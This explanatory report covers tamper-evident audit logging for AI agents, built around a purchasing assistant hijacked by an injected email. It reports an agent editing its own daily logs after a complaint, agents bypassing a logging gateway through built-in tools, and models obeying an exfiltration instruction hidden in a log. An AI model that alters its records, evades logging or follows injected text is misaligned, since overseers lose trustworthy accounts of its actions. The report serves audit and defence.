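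The outsider could replace $h_2$ with $h_2'$. The third value would then be wrong, because the software calculated it from the old $h_2$, so the outsider would also have to replace it with $h_3' = H(h_2' \| e_3)$. After that, the whole file would be consistent again. None of this requires a secret, and a computer can recalculate even a long chain quickly.

A hash chain therefore doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite the whole file, unless the latest hash is also stored somewhere that person can't reach. If the accountant received the original $h_3$ at the end of the day, she can compare it with $h_3'$ and see that the log has changed. Since $h_3$ depends on every earlier entry, she can detect the change without keeping a copy of the log, but she would need a copy to find out which entry was changed.

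*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, periodically signs the latest value or deposits it with a separate trusted service. The time between deposits determines how much recent history an attacker could rewrite unnoticed, so the paper suggests a deposit after every sensitive action where the risk is high. For the purchasing company, that would mean a deposit after every payment.

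Who keeps the deposited value also matters. Storing it on another of the company's own machines protects the log from a hijacked assistant, but not from the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator controls everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues put their values on a public blockchain, which they think is worthwhile when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party. They consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

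In one of two 2026 tests of tampering with agent logs, *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) used a chain whose values also depend on a secret key. Its software detected all 500 attempts to change, delete, reorder or forge entries. This shows that the code works, but the simulated attacker did not have the key, and an attacker who has taken over the machine that writes the log might well have it.

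Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. Their basic hash chain detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because each entry stored the hash of the one before it, and no entry followed the last. An attacker may want to change that entry to hide the most recent action. The basic chain also failed to detect any alternative versions of the log that branched off from the real one, because each version was internally consistent. Comparing the versions with the values on the blockchain exposed all of them.

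### Logging on a machine that an attacker takes over

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) shows how much of a log can survive when an attacker captures the machine that keeps it. One of its examples is an electronic wallet that only occasionally connects to a bank.

The wallet and the bank start with a shared secret key, $A_0$. The wallet uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for each new entry. It then replaces the key with a hash of itself and destroys the old one:

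$$A_{j+1} = H(A_j).$$

Nobody can run a hash function backwards. An attacker who takes over after entry 50 finds the key for entry 51 but cannot work out any earlier key, and so cannot forge earlier entries. The bank still has $A_0$ and can calculate every key in turn to check the log.

The attacker can still delete old entries, but the bank will notice when the wallet next connects, because the attacker cannot produce acceptable replacements. Schneier and Kelsey stress that cryptography can only detect deletion. To prevent it, the machine would need something like a write-once disk or a paper printout.

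From entry 51 onwards, the attacker has the current key and can write anything, so no security measure can make those entries trustworthy. Schneier and Kelsey recommend sending each entry straight to a trusted machine instead if the logging machine has a fast and reliable connection.

This limit is serious for prompt injection because the disputed entry comes after the attack. The email reaches the purchasing assistant at 9.12, and the payment follows at 9.14. If the assistant's tools can reach the logging software, the 1998 method protects only the undisputed entries from before the email arrived. A hijacked model does not automatically control the software around it, but some agents have that access. Ash, one of the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study, edited its own daily logs when a stranger complained. A purchasing assistant is usually online, so the company can have the payment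 system write the entry and store it on another machine.

### Missing entries

Log entries can disappear without any attack. Jing, whose design puts four separate roles between the agent and the computer, tested what happens when several programs write to its log at once. The log lost 9.66% of records with two programs writing, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines were left incomplete, and the software reported no error. The same log had been complete in Jing's main tests, where actions ran one after another, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the fault.

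Jing then made the programs take turns and had each one confirm that its record had reached the disk. This eliminated losses with up to eight writers, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. The log-reading software also skipped damaged lines without warning, so Jing recommends a separate check that counts them. The percentages come from one Windows computer and would differ elsewhere, but any company whose agents write to a shared file without taking turns could have the same problem.

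A hash chain calculated over the surviving records would have passed every check. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that an action that was never recorded does not affect the log's signatures, its hash chain or the values deposited elsewhere.

In an example about an invented company, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's own log shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that it did not log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. An auditor can't tell which of these happened because the gateway recorded only the shared account, not the program that sent each email.

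The purchasing company can compare its payment log with its bank statement in the same way. It should look for transfers with no log entry, which point to a missing record, and for log entries with no transfer, which point to a failed payment or a false record.

An agent can also bypass the log. Kodathala connected two agent products to the gateway but left their built-in tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway, so the gateway logged nothing. Kodathala recommends removing the built-in tools and keeping passwords and keys on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses the gateway has no credentials to use.

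### False entries

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain can expose a log that was false from the start. They added a chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because the harness had calculated it from the false text.

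A second log, kept by separate software outside the harness, exposed all 28. It recorded every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. The researchers checked each log against the other to find what was missing from the harness's log and what had been invented or altered in it.

The researchers then fixed their comparison rules and collected 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. They altered copies of 66 of the logs, and the comparison detected 64 of the changes. It also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, correctly, because they were incomplete. All 15 came from SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected them and requested a single call, but recorded neither the model's message nor its own rejection. Every line in such a log is true, and a reader cannot tell from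 it that anything is missing.

The rules performed this well only after the researchers added exemptions. On an earlier set, the rules had flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, mostly because of one harmless feature of how agents end a run. A company should expect to make similar adjustments for each new log format. The experiment also assumes a harness that alters the logs, and an ordinary injection would first have to take control of the harness.

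The outside log can also contain false information. In 14 more runs, the harness changed failed test results into passes before the model saw them. The log of messages accurately recorded the false results, and a model that read it was misled. In all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, the researchers detected the change from the exit code, a number that the test program itself returns when it finishes. Similarly, the bank's confirmation of which account received the money is better evidence than any message about whom the assistant paid.

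### Finding the right entry

Accurate logs are of little use if nobody can find the relevant entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted an injection in a simulated log and looked for the safety check on the resulting action. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of labelled fields returned only the relevant one. They designed both the incident and the searches, so the difference is probably smaller in practice, but labelled fields clearly help.

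Large logs can also slow an agent's work. In Jing's system, the software looks up an approval in the log before it acts. With 50,000 lines, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. Jing then made the software search from the end of the file, which cut the time to less than one millisecond, but finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce 50,000 lines within a month or two.

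Even attentive readers miss a lot. Dai and colleagues showed logs to three models and a group of volunteers and asked whether anyone had altered them:

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini also flagged two in five of the unaltered logs, which makes its 85% less impressive. Giving the models the outside log as well did not make them noticeably better at identifying the fault in a run. Fayyazi and colleagues had a similar result when they gave agents an accurate activity log before asking for a report. A program that compares two logs line by line is more reliable than a reader given either log.

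### When every entry is correct

Without provenance, even a log with all four properties can show that the payment was authorised but not that an outsider's text prompted it. The field for what the agent had read helps if the company kept the emails, because an investigator can use the digest to confirm that a stored email is the one the assistant opened. But nobody can reliably say which emails influenced the model, so if the assistant had opened forty that morning, the field lists all forty and the investigator has to read them all.

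Records of approval have a similar limit. Zhao and colleagues note that a log can prove that someone approved an action, but not what that person understood about it.

Having a language model read the emails and the log would put the outsider's text in that model's context as well. Kodathala tested five models on a harmless log with an instruction to send out data hidden in the middle. The log came in four lengths, from about 500 to 48,000 tokens. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B tried to obey at all four lengths, and GPT-5 mini never did. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused at the shortest length but tried to obey at the other three, while Gemini 3 Flash tried only at about 4,000 tokens. The gateway blocked all 12 attempts.

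This was a small test of models that newer ones have since overtaken, so it provides little evidence of how often a current model would obey an injected instruction. But it shows that text isn't made safe by being moved into a log. A model that reads logs should have no tools for sending data or changing records. Its summary also needs checking, because an injected instruction could tell it to leave out a suspicious payment.

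### Storage and privacy

These logs need fairly little storage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulation, an entry took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log, and took about 0.05 milliseconds to write. They estimate that depositing a value on a low-cost blockchain after every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries. Recording everything the model reads and writes takes more space. Dai and colleagues' outside log, as they stored it, was 2.78 times the size of the logs it was used to check, although they calculate that 1.08 times would be enough.

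Privacy is a harder problem. A log detailed enough to investigate a fraud contains bank details, names and perhaps whole emails, and a copy on another machine gives thieves a second target. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each entry with its own key, so the company can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest private. The other entries lose that protection if a court orders the company to hand over the key from which it derives a whole batch of entry keys.

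Deleting personal data is also difficult, because removing an entry breaks the chain. Kodathala's gateway calculates the chain from a digest of the content and stores the encrypted content separately. The company can erase the content later without affecting the chain, and the log records the erasure. A digest can still reveal a short value such as an account number, because someone can hash every plausible number until one matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that this kind of erasure may not always satisfy European data protection law.

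Erasing the supplier's email would also destroy the evidence of the outsider's instruction. The company therefore has to keep such material for at least as long as a fraud might go undetected, which for a payment could be until the real supplier complains.

### The rules on logging

NIST's SP 800-53 is a general catalogue of security controls, not specific to AI agents. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, a page from the US government's security programme for cloud services, reproduces its logging controls. The main one, AU-9, requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named staff when it detects any of these.

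AU-9 has seven optional additions, including write-once media, cryptographic protection, storage on a physically separate system, and a rule that two people must authorise a deletion. FedRAMP requires separate storage and cryptographic protection only in Class D, which has the longest list of requirements. Separate storage seems a sensible minimum in any class for an agent that can run commands on its own machine.

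Other controls in the catalogue cover some of the remaining problems. AU-5 requires an alert when logging fails, but the losses in Jing's test were silent, so something would have had to detect them first. AU-6 requires staff to review the logs regularly. AU-3 requires each record to include the type of event, its time, source and outcome, and the identities involved. It does not specifically require the text that influenced an action, so a company would have to add that itself.

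The EU's AI Act is less specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article does not require tamper-evident logs or specify who should write them. Zhao and colleagues point out that it also does not establish which records would settle a particular claim. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear delegation and oversight.

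These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028. An assistant that only pays invoices probably belongs to neither group, so Article 12 would not require the purchasing company to keep a log.
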